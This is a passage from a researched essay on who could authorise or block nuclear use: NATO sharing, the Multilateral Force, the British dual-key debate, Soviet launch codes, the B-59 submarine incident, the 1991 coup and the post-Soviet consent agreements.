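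The two readings mostly accept the same facts but differ over what the United States would do after a host refused to take part. If a president wanted a limited strike partly to show that the alliance was united, a German refusal could defeat the purpose even if American aircraft were available. If he believed that Russian missiles were about to hit the United States, the refusal might not delay him. The hosts' power is therefore best described as a veto over their own participation, which may or may not prevent the strike.

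Majnemer argues that hosts must rely on trust for the rest, and that President Trump has given them reasons to doubt American promises. But she also argues that replacing trust with a firmer veto would weaken deterrence. An adversary has less reason to fear a strike if more governments can block it, so the bombs would give less protection to allies such as Poland. A Polish government might reasonably prefer that Germany had no veto over bombs meant to deter an attack on Poland.

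Control is also central to a legal dispute. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and Article II forbids the treaty's other members to receive either. NATO answers that the United States keeps control of the bombs and that Washington and Moscow settled the matter before they agreed the treaty's final text. *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025), from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, asks whether the Soviet Union accepted every part of sharing, including the training of allied personnel, and why Russia's position changed in the 2010s.

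NATO's argument is hardest to defend when an allied pilot takes off with an unlocked American bomb, because he then controls it in any ordinary sense. The United States answers that the treaty would no longer apply in such a war. A host's refusal to fly doesn't raise this problem, because a government that keeps its pilots on the ground never receives a weapon.

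## Proposals to give allies a firmer veto: the Multilateral Force and British cruise missiles

In the early 1960s, the United States offered its allies a more formal share of control over nuclear weapons than consultation gave them. Under the Multilateral Force (MLF), NATO members would jointly own a fleet armed with Polaris nuclear missiles, and each ship would have a multinational crew. The allies never built the fleet. Twenty years later, Britain could have sought its own key to the American cruise missiles on its soil, but it relied on a promise instead.

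### A fleet with several owners

Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, Europeans had more reason to doubt that the United States would fight a nuclear war for them. Washington feared that West Germany would seek its own nuclear weapons, perhaps with French help. The Wilson Center's *Present at the Undoing*, a history based on Dutch cabinet minutes, explains that the Multilateral Force (MLF) was meant to give allies a part in nuclear affairs while bringing all Western arsenals under NATO.

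In February 1963 Livingston Merchant, the ambassador about to present the Multilateral Force plan in Europe, estimated that eight submarines would cost $1.8 billion and that 25 surface ships would cost slightly more. He preferred surface ships, partly because Europeans could build them. Time's *NATO Facts Without Flowers* reported a later version with 20 ships. West Germany expected to pay 40% of the cost, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Germany and MLF*.

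### Who could fire and who could block

Kennedy saw the difficulty before Merchant left. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he wondered whether the fleet could attract anyone unless the United States gave up its veto, which he saw no justification for doing. Merchant suggested unanimity. The United States would keep its veto, and every other member would have one too. (He called this the "reciprocal relinquishment of the veto by all", an odd description of a rule that gives everyone a veto. He presumably meant that nobody would have a special one.)

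Negotiators considered several formulas over the next two years. Majority voting is included in the table for comparison.

| Formula | Needed to fire | Who could block |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every member | Any one member |
| Majority vote | More than half the members | At least half the members together |
| British plan, 1964 | The United States, Britain and the non-nuclear members as a group | Any of those three |
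| US veto, open to later review | US consent, plus whatever else the charter required | The United States, unless all members agreed to change the charter |

Kennedy would not accept majority voting, because it would have let the allies fire the missiles against American wishes. Gerard Smith, an American official who worked on the plan, suggested requiring less than unanimity only for other decisions, such as production, deployment and targeting. In *Dictabelt from Mr Smith* (1963), he added that members might reconsider the unanimity rule as they gained experience. He also argued that the American veto protected Europeans, because without it the other members might begin to push the United States out.

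Kennedy approved unanimity as the American position in February 1963. At the same meeting he learned that the MLF would require a change in the law on warhead custody, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. His negotiators wanted the United States to exercise control "at the summit", as the other members would, rather than through American custodians at every level down to the warhead. Kennedy was reluctant at first but seems to have accepted this. The American veto in the MLF would have depended much more on the central procedure for ordering a launch than it did under nuclear sharing, where an ally's pilot depended on an American who physically held the bomb.

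The formula for a later review caused the most trouble. American officials hinted that they might reconsider their veto if Europe united politically. West Germany's defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, talked openly of persuading the Americans to give up any special veto once the force existed. But his American counterpart, Robert McNamara, insisted that he had told von Hassel "categorically" that the United States would keep it.

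Harold Wilson's new Labour government in Britain doubted that the Germans had understood. In talks on 7 December 1964, recorded in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1964), the British foreign secretary, Patrick Gordon Walker, asked for a clear American commitment. George Ball, the US under secretary of state, did not want to say "never", because that would help French President Charles de Gaulle argue that Europe could not rely on Washington. Ball pointed out that Britain would have its own veto. Gordon Walker replied that this was not enough protection, because one country could hold out against the others for only so long.

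Gordon Walker wanted the United States to keep its veto because it could withstand its allies' anger over a refusal. Under a unanimity rule, a small member may have the same right to refuse as a large one but be far less able to withstand that anger.

Britain proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force instead, made up mostly of national submarines and bombers, with some mixed crews. Denis Healey, the defence secretary, described at least three vetoes, one each for the United States and Britain and one for the non-nuclear members, who would decide among themselves how to use it. West Germany might get its own veto for equality. Two days later, according to another record in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1964), Healey asked whether a veto should be physical, using a PAL, or only legal. Wilson mentioned telling the Soviets that the MLF would put German fingers on "the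 safety catch", not the trigger.

On 17 December President Johnson settled the American wording in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964). Any charter had to require American consent to fire. If major European nations achieved full political unity, with one authority able to decide on nuclear use, the United States would accept "reconsideration" of the charter. Any revision would need every member's approval, however, so the United States could still refuse to give up its veto.

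### A German role without German weapons

The main argument for the MLF was that West Germany could share responsibility for nuclear weapons without owning any by itself. Walt Rostow, a State Department planner, told Kennedy that the Germans were not much interested in control for the time being, but wanted "first-class citizenship" in the alliance and a force that would tie the United States to Europe. McNamara told the British that von Hassel also worried that some Germans would push for more if West Germany had no role.

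If Rostow was right, a share in the fleet could have satisfied the Germans even if it never let them fire anything. But that also made the fleet hard to justify militarily. Kennedy suspected that the Germans would lose interest once they saw "how little they were getting for their money". McNamara had told von Hassel that the fleet would replace part of the American nuclear force rather than add to it. A German veto would have covered the fleet's missiles, but the United States would have kept a much larger arsenal whose use no ally could block.

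The Dutch defence minister called the MLF "inefficient, superfluous, and therefore undesirable", since the West already had more nuclear weapons than it needed and was short of money for conventional ones. A colleague objected that it would simply give the Germans access to nuclear weapons. Healey thought the promise about a united Europe could undo non-proliferation, because countries without nuclear weapons might one day inherit the force. American officials saw the MLF as an alternative to more national arsenals, and Johnson insisted that any agreement include strong commitments against spreading nuclear weapons. Both views were plausible, because whether the MLF would spread nuclear weapons depended on who controlled it after the American veto ended.

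Unanimity also risked paralysis, because a single government that hesitated, or that nobody could reach, would have stopped the whole fleet from firing. In December 1964, Sir Solly Zuckerman, a British scientific adviser, warned that one element of the force could trigger the rest, and that there could be no real command if participation were subdivided.

### How the plan ended

In his December memorandum, Johnson also told American officials not to press for a binding agreement. According to the Wilson Center, he then leaked the memorandum to the *New York Times* so that the plan's supporters in his administration would comply. Officials kept discussing the MLF into 1966, but without American pressure it had little chance.

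The dispute over vetoes was a large part of why the MLF failed, though France's opposition also mattered. In late 1964 de Gaulle was threatening to stop taking part in the European Economic Community over grain prices, and Dutch ministers feared that the MLF would drive him further away. The Dutch had agreed to send 20–25 men to a trial ship with a mixed crew, but never decided whether to join the force. The British alternative also failed, and the Wilson Center suggests that it may have served mainly to kill the MLF.

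According to the U.S. State Department's history of the period, German Chancellor Ludwig Erhard brought Johnson another proposal for shared weapons in December 1965, but France's break with NATO's military command a few months later diverted attention from it. Johnson was still asking for options with and without a NATO force in April 1966, in the U.S. State Department's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 345*. That December the allies settled for the Nuclear Planning Group, which gave them a part in planning but no missiles.

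### Cruise missiles without a British key

In December 1979 NATO decided to base 464 American cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II missiles in Europe unless arms talks with the Soviet Union made this unnecessary. Britain agreed to take 160 of the cruise missiles, each with one warhead. The United States would own and operate them. The first reached the air base at Greenham Common on 14 November 1983.

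Washington had offered the host countries a dual key if they bought the missiles and supplied the crews, roughly the arrangement Britain had with Thor. Britain rejected the offer in 1979. The defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, explained why on 1 February 1983 in a written answer in Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament. He said a dual key could cost "many hundreds of millions of pounds" and require more than 1,000 British personnel, and that this was not sensible when the government was satisfied with its existing arrangements. Three weeks later his junior minister, Peter Blaker, put the cost at about £1 billion over ten years, excluding personnel, according to Hansard.

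The £1 billion was the price of owning the missile force rather than just adding a British key. William Rodgers, a former Labour defence minister who had joined the new Social Democratic Party, made this point in a debate on 7 February, and he believed the Americans would agree to a key without selling Britain the missiles. Blaker replied, according to Hansard, that under every earlier dual-key arrangement the host country had owned the missile or other means of delivery. But he admitted that the government had not discussed the matter with Washington since 1979. Ministers therefore had no estimate from Washington of what a key alone would cost.

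They relied instead on an understanding from 1951, published the following year, that the use of American bases in an emergency "would be a matter for joint decision". When Rodgers asked whether using a base included arming and launching a missile, Blaker would not say. In May the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said more explicitly that no nuclear weapon would be "fired or launched from British territory" without the British prime minister's agreement.

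### The reasons ministers gave in private

The UK Cabinet's *Basing of United States Cruise Missiles* (1983), the secret minutes of a meeting Thatcher held on 8 March, records ministers' objections to asking for a key. They thought a request would suggest that Britain wanted to restrain the United States rather than ensure that it would defend its allies. It might also damage American cooperation on Trident, the submarine missile Britain was buying. Italy would probably ask for a key too. West Germany would not accept even an indirect share in controlling missiles that could reach the Soviet Union, and would take them only if another European country did so on similar terms. Ministers therefore feared that a British key could undo NATO's 1979 decision to deploy the missiles. The minutes do not list cost among the objections.

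They had reason to worry about the American reaction. Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official, had told a British delegation that the phrase "joint control", as opposed to "joint decision", was causing great concern in Washington. In November, Heseltine told the Commons that there was "no American argument against" a dual key, according to Hansard. That may have been true of the 1979 offer, but it left out the concerns the Americans were raising in 1983.

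The ministers thought it "hardly conceivable" that a president would ignore the understanding. They also noted that if he expected Britain to refuse, he could use many other weapons under sole American control. A German veto over the MLF would not have covered those weapons either.

The two governments disagreed more seriously about moving the missiles. In a crisis, crews would drive them off their bases to make them harder to destroy. Britain wanted a joint decision before that happened, while the Americans regarded it as a military commander's responsibility. Thatcher's group was willing to let NATO's supreme commander move them in an emergency without political approval. Yet when an MP asked in November about the Americans moving them off base without a joint decision, Heseltine answered, "That will not happen." His assurance was too strong unless the exception for emergencies had been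 dropped by then.

### The public argument for a lock

Supporters of a key wanted what the Liberal MP David Penhaligon called a "physical 'No'". He worried that a maverick president could fire the missiles whatever the British government did. Lord Kennet, a Social Democrat, argued that American bombers in Britain had needed no key because, unlike missiles, they could be recalled. According to Hansard, he also asked in the Lords who would count as "the United States" if the president was dead or had delegated authority to a military commander. In either case, a promise between two leaders might not bind the person who gave the order.

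About 35 MPs from Thatcher's own party also signed a motion for a dual key, which its sponsor, Alan Clark, later agreed to withdraw. On 25 October 1983, American troops invaded Grenada, a Commonwealth country, although Britain disagreed. Six days later, the Commons debated the missiles. The Liberals and Social Democrats proposed that Britain pay for a dual key. Their leader in the debate, David Steel, quoted McNamara as saying in the 1960s that consultation was not a veto and left the final decision to the United States. A minister answered that the current understanding required agreement, not just consultation, and that President Reagan had confirmed this in May.

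Heseltine gave further reasons against a British key in the same debate, recorded in Hansard. He argued that announcing conditions on using the missiles would make Soviet planners more certain about how NATO would respond, and that Americans might demand a key to Britain's own nuclear force. The first argument is hard to reconcile with the promise he was defending. Thatcher had already announced that the missiles needed a British prime minister's consent, so a key would have added no new condition. It could weaken deterrence only if Soviet planners doubted that the promise would hold, in which case British voters could reasonably doubt it too.

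Healey, now in opposition, complained that for the first time Britain would be unable to physically prevent the launch of missiles based on its soil. Heseltine had argued when he opened the debate that Healey never asked the Americans for such controls while in office. The government won the vote by 144.

Many voters did not trust the American promise. On 28 October the pollster MORI interviewed 1,032 adults in the street. Ipsos' *Grenada, Lebanon and Nuclear Weapons* reports that 73% thought the United States would fire the missiles even if the British government objected, and 20% thought it would not. Only 51% opposed basing the missiles in Britain, so some people who distrusted the promise did not oppose the missiles. Opposition had been 54% in January, when MORI used the same wording, according to Ipsos' *Cruise missiles*.

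Peers cited another poll in which 94% wanted a dual key, but did not name the pollster. Steel said that only 6% supported deploying the missiles without one. If he was describing the same result, the other 94% might have included people who wanted no missiles at all, and the poll would be weaker evidence of support for a dual key than the peers suggested.

### Disputed vetoes and an untested promise

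The MLF negotiators agreed that the United States would have a veto at the start, but disagreed about whether it should be permanent and how the allies should share the remaining power to block. The American and British governments had already agreed that both leaders must consent to any use of the cruise missiles. The dispute was mostly within Britain, over whether that agreement needed a lock to enforce it.

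Thatcher's ministers planned to increase the British presence around the missiles by adding about 200 members of the RAF Regiment to the 220 already promised. British troops would then make up as much as two-thirds of the force guarding the missiles. Heseltine presented this as a physical partnership, but the launch crews were American, and the guards could at most obstruct the missiles' movement. When *The Sun* reported that British troops would have permission to shoot Americans who took the missiles out without consent, Heseltine dismissed the story.

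At the March meeting, ministers also discussed a safeguard stronger than a promise but weaker than a physical lock. The prime minister could send consent to the base through British channels, and an order to fire would not be valid until that consent arrived. This would have given Britain a separate say at the launch site without requiring it to buy any missiles, though an American crew with its own codes might still have been able to fire without waiting.

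## Requiring several officers and a central code: Soviet and Russian practice

By 1983, crews in the Soviet Union's long-range missile forces needed a code from Moscow before they could fire, a condition like the one Thatcher's ministers discussed. The code protected the Soviet leadership against its own officers and gave no other government a say.

### Warheads under one command, missiles under another

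The older Soviet safeguard was to keep warheads in separate custody from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them. A specialised organisation, which from the late 1950s was the 12th Main Directorate of the Defence Ministry, stored and maintained the warheads, while other units operated the missiles and aircraft. In Cuba in 1962, Major General Igor Statsenko commanded the missile division and Nikolai Beloborodov was in charge of all the nuclear warheads, according to reports by the two men that the National Security Archive has published. Statsenko's troops could prepare a missile, but they needed Beloborodov's people to supply the warhead.

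Both officers took orders from the same government, so neither had a say in whether to go to war. The separation kept one general from starting a nuclear war alone.

That protection weakens once the warhead is on the missile, and a missile meant to answer an attack within minutes must have its warhead fitted in advance. The United States had faced the same problem when its engineers sealed the fissile core inside the bomb. Over the next two decades, Soviet engineers installed blocking devices in the long-range forces, and the General Staff, which directs the armed forces from Moscow, kept the unblocking codes.

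### From the briefcase to the launch crew

The president's part of the system is Cheget, a communications terminal in a briefcase. People called it the "nuclear button", but pressing a button on it would not launch anything by itself. The World's *Moscow, December 25, 1991* (2016) describes Mikhail Gorbachev's as a black Samsonite case weighing 3.3 pounds, with a gold lock. Officers followed him with it to the Kremlin, onto aircraft and to his country house.

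The best short account of the system is by Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, who translated testimony that Soviet prosecutors collected after the coup of August 1991. Together with descriptions by former officers and Western specialists, it suggests this order of events:

1. The president confers with other senior officials over Kavkaz, a communications network for leaders who are deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.
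2. He uses the briefcase to send his authorisation to a central command post.
3. The General Staff turns the authorisation into launch orders, adds the unblocking codes and sends both down a wider network called Kazbek.
4. The launch crews use the codes and fire.

The first two steps are better documented because the officers who ran the president's terminal described it to criminal investigators. President Boris Yeltsin also announced that he had used his briefcase on 25 January 1995, when Russian officers briefly thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a threat. Nobody has published the procedure for the last two steps, and outsiders know them mostly from retired officers and Bruce Blair, who also studied the Soviet system.

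Blair described an important exception to the fourth step. *Nuclear Codes and the Coup* quotes him as saying that a central command post could fire some newer Soviet missiles by remote control, so their crews could "essentially go to sleep". The people at the centre would not need those crews' cooperation, so the crews would not provide a safeguard in addition to the code.

Witnesses at a Senate hearing after the coup said that actions in the chain had time limits, and that the blocking system switched itself back on if the time ran out. An authorisation therefore lapsed automatically, unlike an American launch code. Blair told the same hearing that the system was also designed for speed. Soviet leaders wanted to be able to release their weapons within the 15 to 30 minutes an American missile would take to arrive.

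### Three briefcases, but how many votes?

The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a terminal. No available account describes a rule requiring all three to agree, and the accounts contradict one another.

| Source | What a launch required | Could the president alone block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, whose General Staff unit served the president's terminal | A connected presidential terminal | Yes |
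| *Time*, 1992 | Two of the three sets | No |
| Yuri Maslyukov, who supervised the Soviet defence industry | The General Staff alone, for a retaliatory strike | No |

The second row is based on *Where Is the Football*, a report Time published after the coup. It said that Yeltsin's set worked only together with the defence minister's, and that the third set could replace either. Under this 2-of-3 rule, the two military men could act without the president. If the magazine was right, the force could still fire with any one holder dead or unwilling, which was probably the purpose.

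Boldyrev told prosecutors that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the entire system. But Maslyukov said the General Staff could retaliate without the president, and Blair came to a similar conclusion. According to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button*, the chief prosecutor, Valentin Stepankov, concluded that the army's top generals and the KGB, the Soviet security service, had controlled the nuclear forces, and that the briefcase was not essential.

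Boldyrev and Maslyukov may both have been right about different modes of operation. Tsypkin refers to a manual mode as well as the automated one. Boldyrev's unit ran the automated link, and he would naturally have described what happened to it when a terminal went dead. A second route for retaliation would also make sense in a system whose designers expected American missiles to hit Moscow first. (They built another system, Perimeter, for the case in which the leadership was already dead.)

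Calling the briefcases "votes" is misleading on any of these accounts, because the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff served under the president, and nobody has shown that they had a right to refuse him. Their terminals let them take part in the decision and served as backups. Their power came instead from their subordinates, who held the codes and ran the command posts.

### What happened on B-59

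The submarines that the Soviet Union sent to Cuba in 1962 had none of this equipment. Four diesel boats left the Kola Bay on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo among its 22. Each warhead had a yield of about 15 kilotons, similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb. The American sailors who hunted the boats did not know about the nuclear torpedoes.

By Saturday 27 October, a group of ships led by the aircraft carrier *Randolph* had surrounded B-59, commanded by Captain Valentin Savitsky. The batteries were nearly flat, the temperature in most compartments was 45–50°C, and men were fainting. The Americans dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signal three days earlier, but the submarine commanders later said the explanation never reached them, according to the National Security Archive (2012). Savitsky could not easily tell from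 inside the submarine whether the charges were a signal or an attack.

Two other officers matter to the story. Ivan Maslennikov was the deputy commander for political affairs. Vasily Arkhipov was chief of staff of the brigade to which all four boats belonged. (Popular accounts often promote Arkhipov to commander of the flotilla, but the brigade's commander, Vitaly Agafonov, was on another boat, B-4.)

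| Witness | Where he was | What he recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov, head of the radio intercept team | Inside B-59 | Underwater, Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready, then consulted the other two and surfaced |
| Anatoly Leonenko, torpedo officer, and Viktor Mikhailov, navigator | Inside B-59 | Savitsky gave such an order underwater and changed his mind; Leonenko described a second scare on the surface |
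| Ryurik Ketov, captain of B-4 | On another boat | After surfacing, Savitsky ordered a dive and the torpedo's preparation, and Arkhipov called him back |
| Arkhipov | On the conning tower with Savitsky | Lights blinded Savitsky, who could not give any order; no mention of a nuclear torpedo |

*Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* gives the best-known version. Savitsky had failed to reach Moscow and thought war might have begun. He summoned the officer in charge of the torpedo and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". Orlov thought Savitsky then managed to control his anger. Orlov recalled that Savitsky consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov before deciding to surface, but he did not describe a vote or report what either man advised.

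In the other version, the confrontation came later that night, after B-59 had surfaced. An American aircraft flew low over the conning tower, switched on a searchlight and fired past the boat. Savitsky took this for an attack. In Ketov's account, a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed him down. Ketov said the order never reached the torpedo officer. According to Peace News's summary of the historian Serhii Plokhy, Leonenko recalled that Savitsky did get down to the control room and that the crew had begun preparing to fire before Arkhipov shouted to them to stop.

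Leonenko was a torpedo officer, so he was better placed than Ketov to know how far the preparations went. But neither man heard the exchange on the tower, and both spoke decades later. Both episodes could have happened, as Leonenko's account implies.

Arkhipov gave his only known public statement at a conference in 1997, the year before he died. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he says that Savitsky "could have" ordered the emergency dive without thinking, and that this would have meant war. He doesn't mention his own part. He was answering a newspaper article based on Orlov's recollections, which he considered an attack on the Soviet armed forces, so he had a motive to make the night sound less dangerous than it was. But he did not contradict the claim that Savitsky nearly used the torpedo.

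The available documents only partly help establish what happened aboard B-59. American deck logs confirm that destroyers signalled to the submarine and that it surfaced on the evening of 27 October. The commanders' own draft report of December 1962 does not mention any incident on board. The National Security Archive takes this to mean that they intended to keep it secret. That is plausible, but the omission would also be consistent with a smaller incident than the one Orlov described. The Russian files on the operation are still closed. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that in 2002 the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. At least one of them, Ketov, later said that Savitsky had given it.

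Savitsky therefore probably ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready at least once, and Arkhipov probably helped to change his mind. It is much less certain how close B-59 came to firing.

### Was there a three-officer rule?

Many retellings include a formal vote. The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Vasili Alexandrovich Arkipov* (2010) that the three officers had agreed privately to fire only if all of them consented, and that Arkhipov alone voted no. Krepon called this a compact among the men on board rather than a regulation, and warned that oral history is only as reliable as the memories behind it. The Past's *Cuban Missile Crisis* presents unanimous consent as a requirement on B-59, while the other three boats needed the consent of only two senior officers. Svetlana Savranskaya, a leading researcher on these submarines, told a newspaper in 2022 that two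 other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order.

Savranskaya's opinion deserves some weight, but nobody has produced a written order containing such a rule. Orlov, the first witness to speak publicly, described only a consultation. If the rule was 2-of-2 on three boats and 3-of-3 on the fourth, the difference came from where the brigade staff happened to travel. Drent (2003) explains in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* that the commander's staff officers were distributed among the four boats, so Arkhipov might as easily have sailed on another one.

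Sherwin, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, quotes Ketov as also attributing the outcome to "mere chance," citing a delay in diving and the prudence of a man who happened to be aboard. Savitsky may have needed Arkhipov's formal consent, but the evidence is stronger that he simply listened to him as a level-headed colleague from brigade headquarters.

### The orders and the officer with the keys

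The commanders' orders are just as uncertain. Ketov recalled that Vice-Admiral Rassokha told them to use the nuclear torpedo if an attack holed the hull, whether underwater or on the surface, or if Moscow gave the order. Rassokha also suggested that they use the nuclear weapons first and work out what to do afterwards, according to Stricker (2023), in *Cuban Missile Crisis*.

The Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, who interviewed seventeen veteran submarine officers, reported a much stricter rule. The Main Naval Staff could authorise the use of conventional torpedoes, but only a special order from the defence minister could release the nuclear one. Drent finds this more credible than an American account that relies on invented dialogue. In that account, a captain eventually opens secret written instructions, which agree with Mozgovoi's version.

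An incident on another of the boats, B-130, supports the strict version. When Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, its security officer warned him that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov was showing off to the political officer, and he told his subordinates that he had no intention of firing, because the explosion would destroy their own boat too. Arkhipov also quoted an instruction that let a captain use conventional weapons if attacked. Specifying "conventional" would be odd if the same permission covered nuclear weapons.

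Perhaps the written orders were strict and an admiral loosened them in conversation. That would explain most of the testimony, and it would mean a frightened captain had two sets of instructions to choose from. None of the accounts of B-59 mentions a hole in its hull, so unless Savitsky had been right about a war, firing would have broken even Rassokha's rules.

A designated officer travelled with each nuclear torpedo and slept beside it. The weapon was not fully ready for combat, and Stricker writes that this officer had to prepare it and was the only person with the keys needed to load it. This was a physical barrier of a kind and another form of separate custody, but the custodian was one man aboard the same submarine. No account mentions a code from Moscow. If Savitsky had insisted, the last obstacle would have been a junior officer who shared his fear and knew as little as he did about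 what was happening on the surface.

A code would have been a stronger safeguard, but these boats had the same radio problem that helped keep PALs off American submarines. Dubivko recounts in *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea* that after B-36 surfaced among American ships, its captain had to transmit his report 48 times before Moscow answered. Savranskaya (2005) concludes in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led commanders to contemplate nuclear use more than once.

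The Soviet high command did not reward restraint. Dubivko heard that Marshal Grechko, who received the captains' reports at the Defence Ministry, said he would rather have sunk than surfaced. But the navy's commander-in-chief, Admiral Gorshkov, ordered that the captains not be punished.

### August 1991: the president's terminal goes dead

The code locks and briefcases were in place by 1991, when a coup by senior officials tested them. On 18 August the group, which called itself the Emergency Committee, confined Gorbachev to his holiday house at Foros in Crimea. Its members included the defence minister, Marshal Dmitri Yazov, and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov.

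Nine officers of the General Staff had travelled with Gorbachev to look after his nuclear terminal. Three at a time kept watch in a guesthouse about 100 metres from where he was staying. They took orders only from him, but the KGB guarded the gates and ran the telephones. At 16:32 all their lines failed except a radio telephone to the local government exchange, and soon after five o'clock the exchange stopped answering too. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the officer on watch that the cut would last 24 hours and that the president knew about it. The officer tried the direct line to Gorbachev, but it was also dead.

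In Moscow, Boldyrev learned of the failure that afternoon. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rockslide near Foros had damaged the cable. Boldyrev had just heard about the Emergency Committee on the radio, and he later implied that this news kept him from believing the explanation.

Boldyrev's superior on the General Staff, General Denisov, ordered the terminal and its officers back to Moscow. Boldyrev could not pass the order on until a deputy head of the KGB let his call through. The officers left Gorbachev's compound by two in the afternoon of 19 August and flew to Moscow that evening in the president's aircraft. They had erased the terminal's memory, so nobody could have used it. Gorbachev had lost the ability to order a strike almost a full day before the terminal left his compound, without anyone needing to touch it.

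Yazov and the chief of the General Staff, General Mikhail Moiseev, still had their briefcases, and Tsypkin counts both men as supporters of the coup. Two briefcases would have been enough under the 2-of-3 rule that *Time* reported. Soviet succession rules also provided a reserve briefcase for the vice-president, Gennady Yanaev, whom the committee had named acting president. Only the military could activate it, and Tsypkin found no evidence that anyone did. He thinks the officers did not want to give it to a man who was drunk throughout the coup and might soon be arrested.

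### What the commanders did

Three service chiefs commanded the long-range nuclear forces: General Yuri Maksimov of the Strategic Rocket Forces, Admiral Vladimir Chernavin of the navy and General Yevgeny Shaposhnikov of the air force. Tsypkin writes that well-informed sources suggest the three agreed to stop the plotters from giving orders to the nuclear forces, and apparently also from switching the control system to its manual mode. R. W. Johnson, in a 2011 book review reproduced on the blog Vukutu, credits Maksimov with the initiative and says the three would have disobeyed any launch order from the committee.

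No record from the three days of the coup shows this agreement. The published evidence consists of memoirs and later interviews, and after the coup collapsed any Soviet general had good reason to say he had opposed it. Shaposhnikov's memoir supports the claim that he doubted the plotters would succeed, but expecting a coup to fail and staying out of it is not quite the same as promising to disobey. There is also no evidence that the plotters ever tried to order a launch, which would have tested any such promise.

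Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on the command system, reported that after Gorbachev's terminal vanished from the network, operators in Moscow deactivated the other two briefcases and kept Yanaev off the Kazbek network. If that is right, the operators cut off Yazov, one of the plotters, even though he was defence minister and a marshal and far outranked them. It remains unclear who told them to do it, when, and whether Moiseev could have made them reverse it.

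*Nuclear Codes and the Coup* reports that the National Security Agency picked up no unusual radio traffic between the General Staff and the rocket forces. On 21 August the Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, insisted that the command structure had not changed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms* (1991). The same newspaper, in *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991), reported that specialists believed the plotters had held all the launch codes. Both statements could be accurate, because the men at the top of the existing command structure had joined the coup.

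Blair told the Senate that a launch by the coup leaders might have been possible. They would have had to persuade the General Staff to give Yanaev a briefcase, and at least one service chief would have had to cooperate.

### Equipment and refusal

Equipment did little to prevent a launch on B-59. The keys could only delay one, and an officer on board held them. Beyond that, avoiding a launch depended on Savitsky listening to someone calmer. Any refusal had to come within minutes, from men on board who knew no more about the crisis than he did.

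The unblocking codes changed who could effectively refuse to launch. In 1991 no missile crew had to judge whether Yanaev was the lawful president, because crews could not fire without the codes. If Blair was right about remote launch, some crews could not have prevented a launch either. The judgement about Yanaev fell to a small number of generals and operators in Moscow, who had better information and more time. The equipment made their refusal effective across the whole force, and would have done the same for their cooperation.

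Tsypkin concludes that the technical barriers worked and that the weakness was political. Officers who served only the president watched the KGB cut him off, and they and their superiors accepted it out of old habit. Yeltsin and Vladimir Putin seem to have drawn the same lesson. Yeltsin broke up the KGB, and by 2004 Putin had given much of it back to the security service but kept his bodyguards, telephones and bunkers under agencies that answered directly to him. As far as Tsypkin could tell, neither president had altered the nuclear command system itself.

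## Sharing a veto among states after the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its long-range nuclear weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, but the launch codes were all in Moscow. The four governments agreed in writing that the Russian president would decide on nuclear use only with the consent of the other three leaders. This agreement is the closest that sovereign states have come to sharing a formal say over one arsenal.

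### What the leaders signed

The leaders made three agreements in just over three weeks.

| Agreement | Signatories | Rule on nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Minsk, 8 December 1991 | Russia, Ukraine, Belarus | "Joint control", with the procedure left to a later agreement |
| Alma-Ata, 21 December | Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan | The Russian president decides "with the consent of" the other leaders, under procedures still to be drawn up |
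| Minsk, 30 December | Eleven former Soviet republics | The Russian president decides in agreement with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and in consultation with the other seven |

The Council of Europe's *Agreements establishing the Commonwealth of Independent States* (1994) reproduces the first two texts. The Alma-Ata clause covered the weapons in Ukraine and Belarus, and only until they were gone. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, signed the agreement, so his consent counted, but the clause did not mention the missiles in Kazakhstan. He told reporters that a separate agreement would cover those, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Won’t Launch 1st Strike, 4 States Pledge*.

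The 30 December agreement extended the rule to all the weapons. It required three leaders to agree and seven others only to be consulted, which separated consent from consultation more clearly than NATO has ever done.

For the four republics with nuclear weapons, this was a 4-of-4 rule. But the same agreement promised "unified control" of the weapons, which was a commitment to a single authority, according to an American legal analysis posted by the Federation of American Scientists. Kyiv could therefore read the agreement as giving it a veto, and Washington could read it as keeping Moscow in charge. American officials had already sent both messages. On 13 December one of them said that each republic had a guaranteed veto over the weapons on its soil, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Is Under ‘Collective’ Control, U.S. Says* (1991). A few hours earlier, NATO's defence ministers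 had called for control "under a single authority".

### A telephone line and a briefcase

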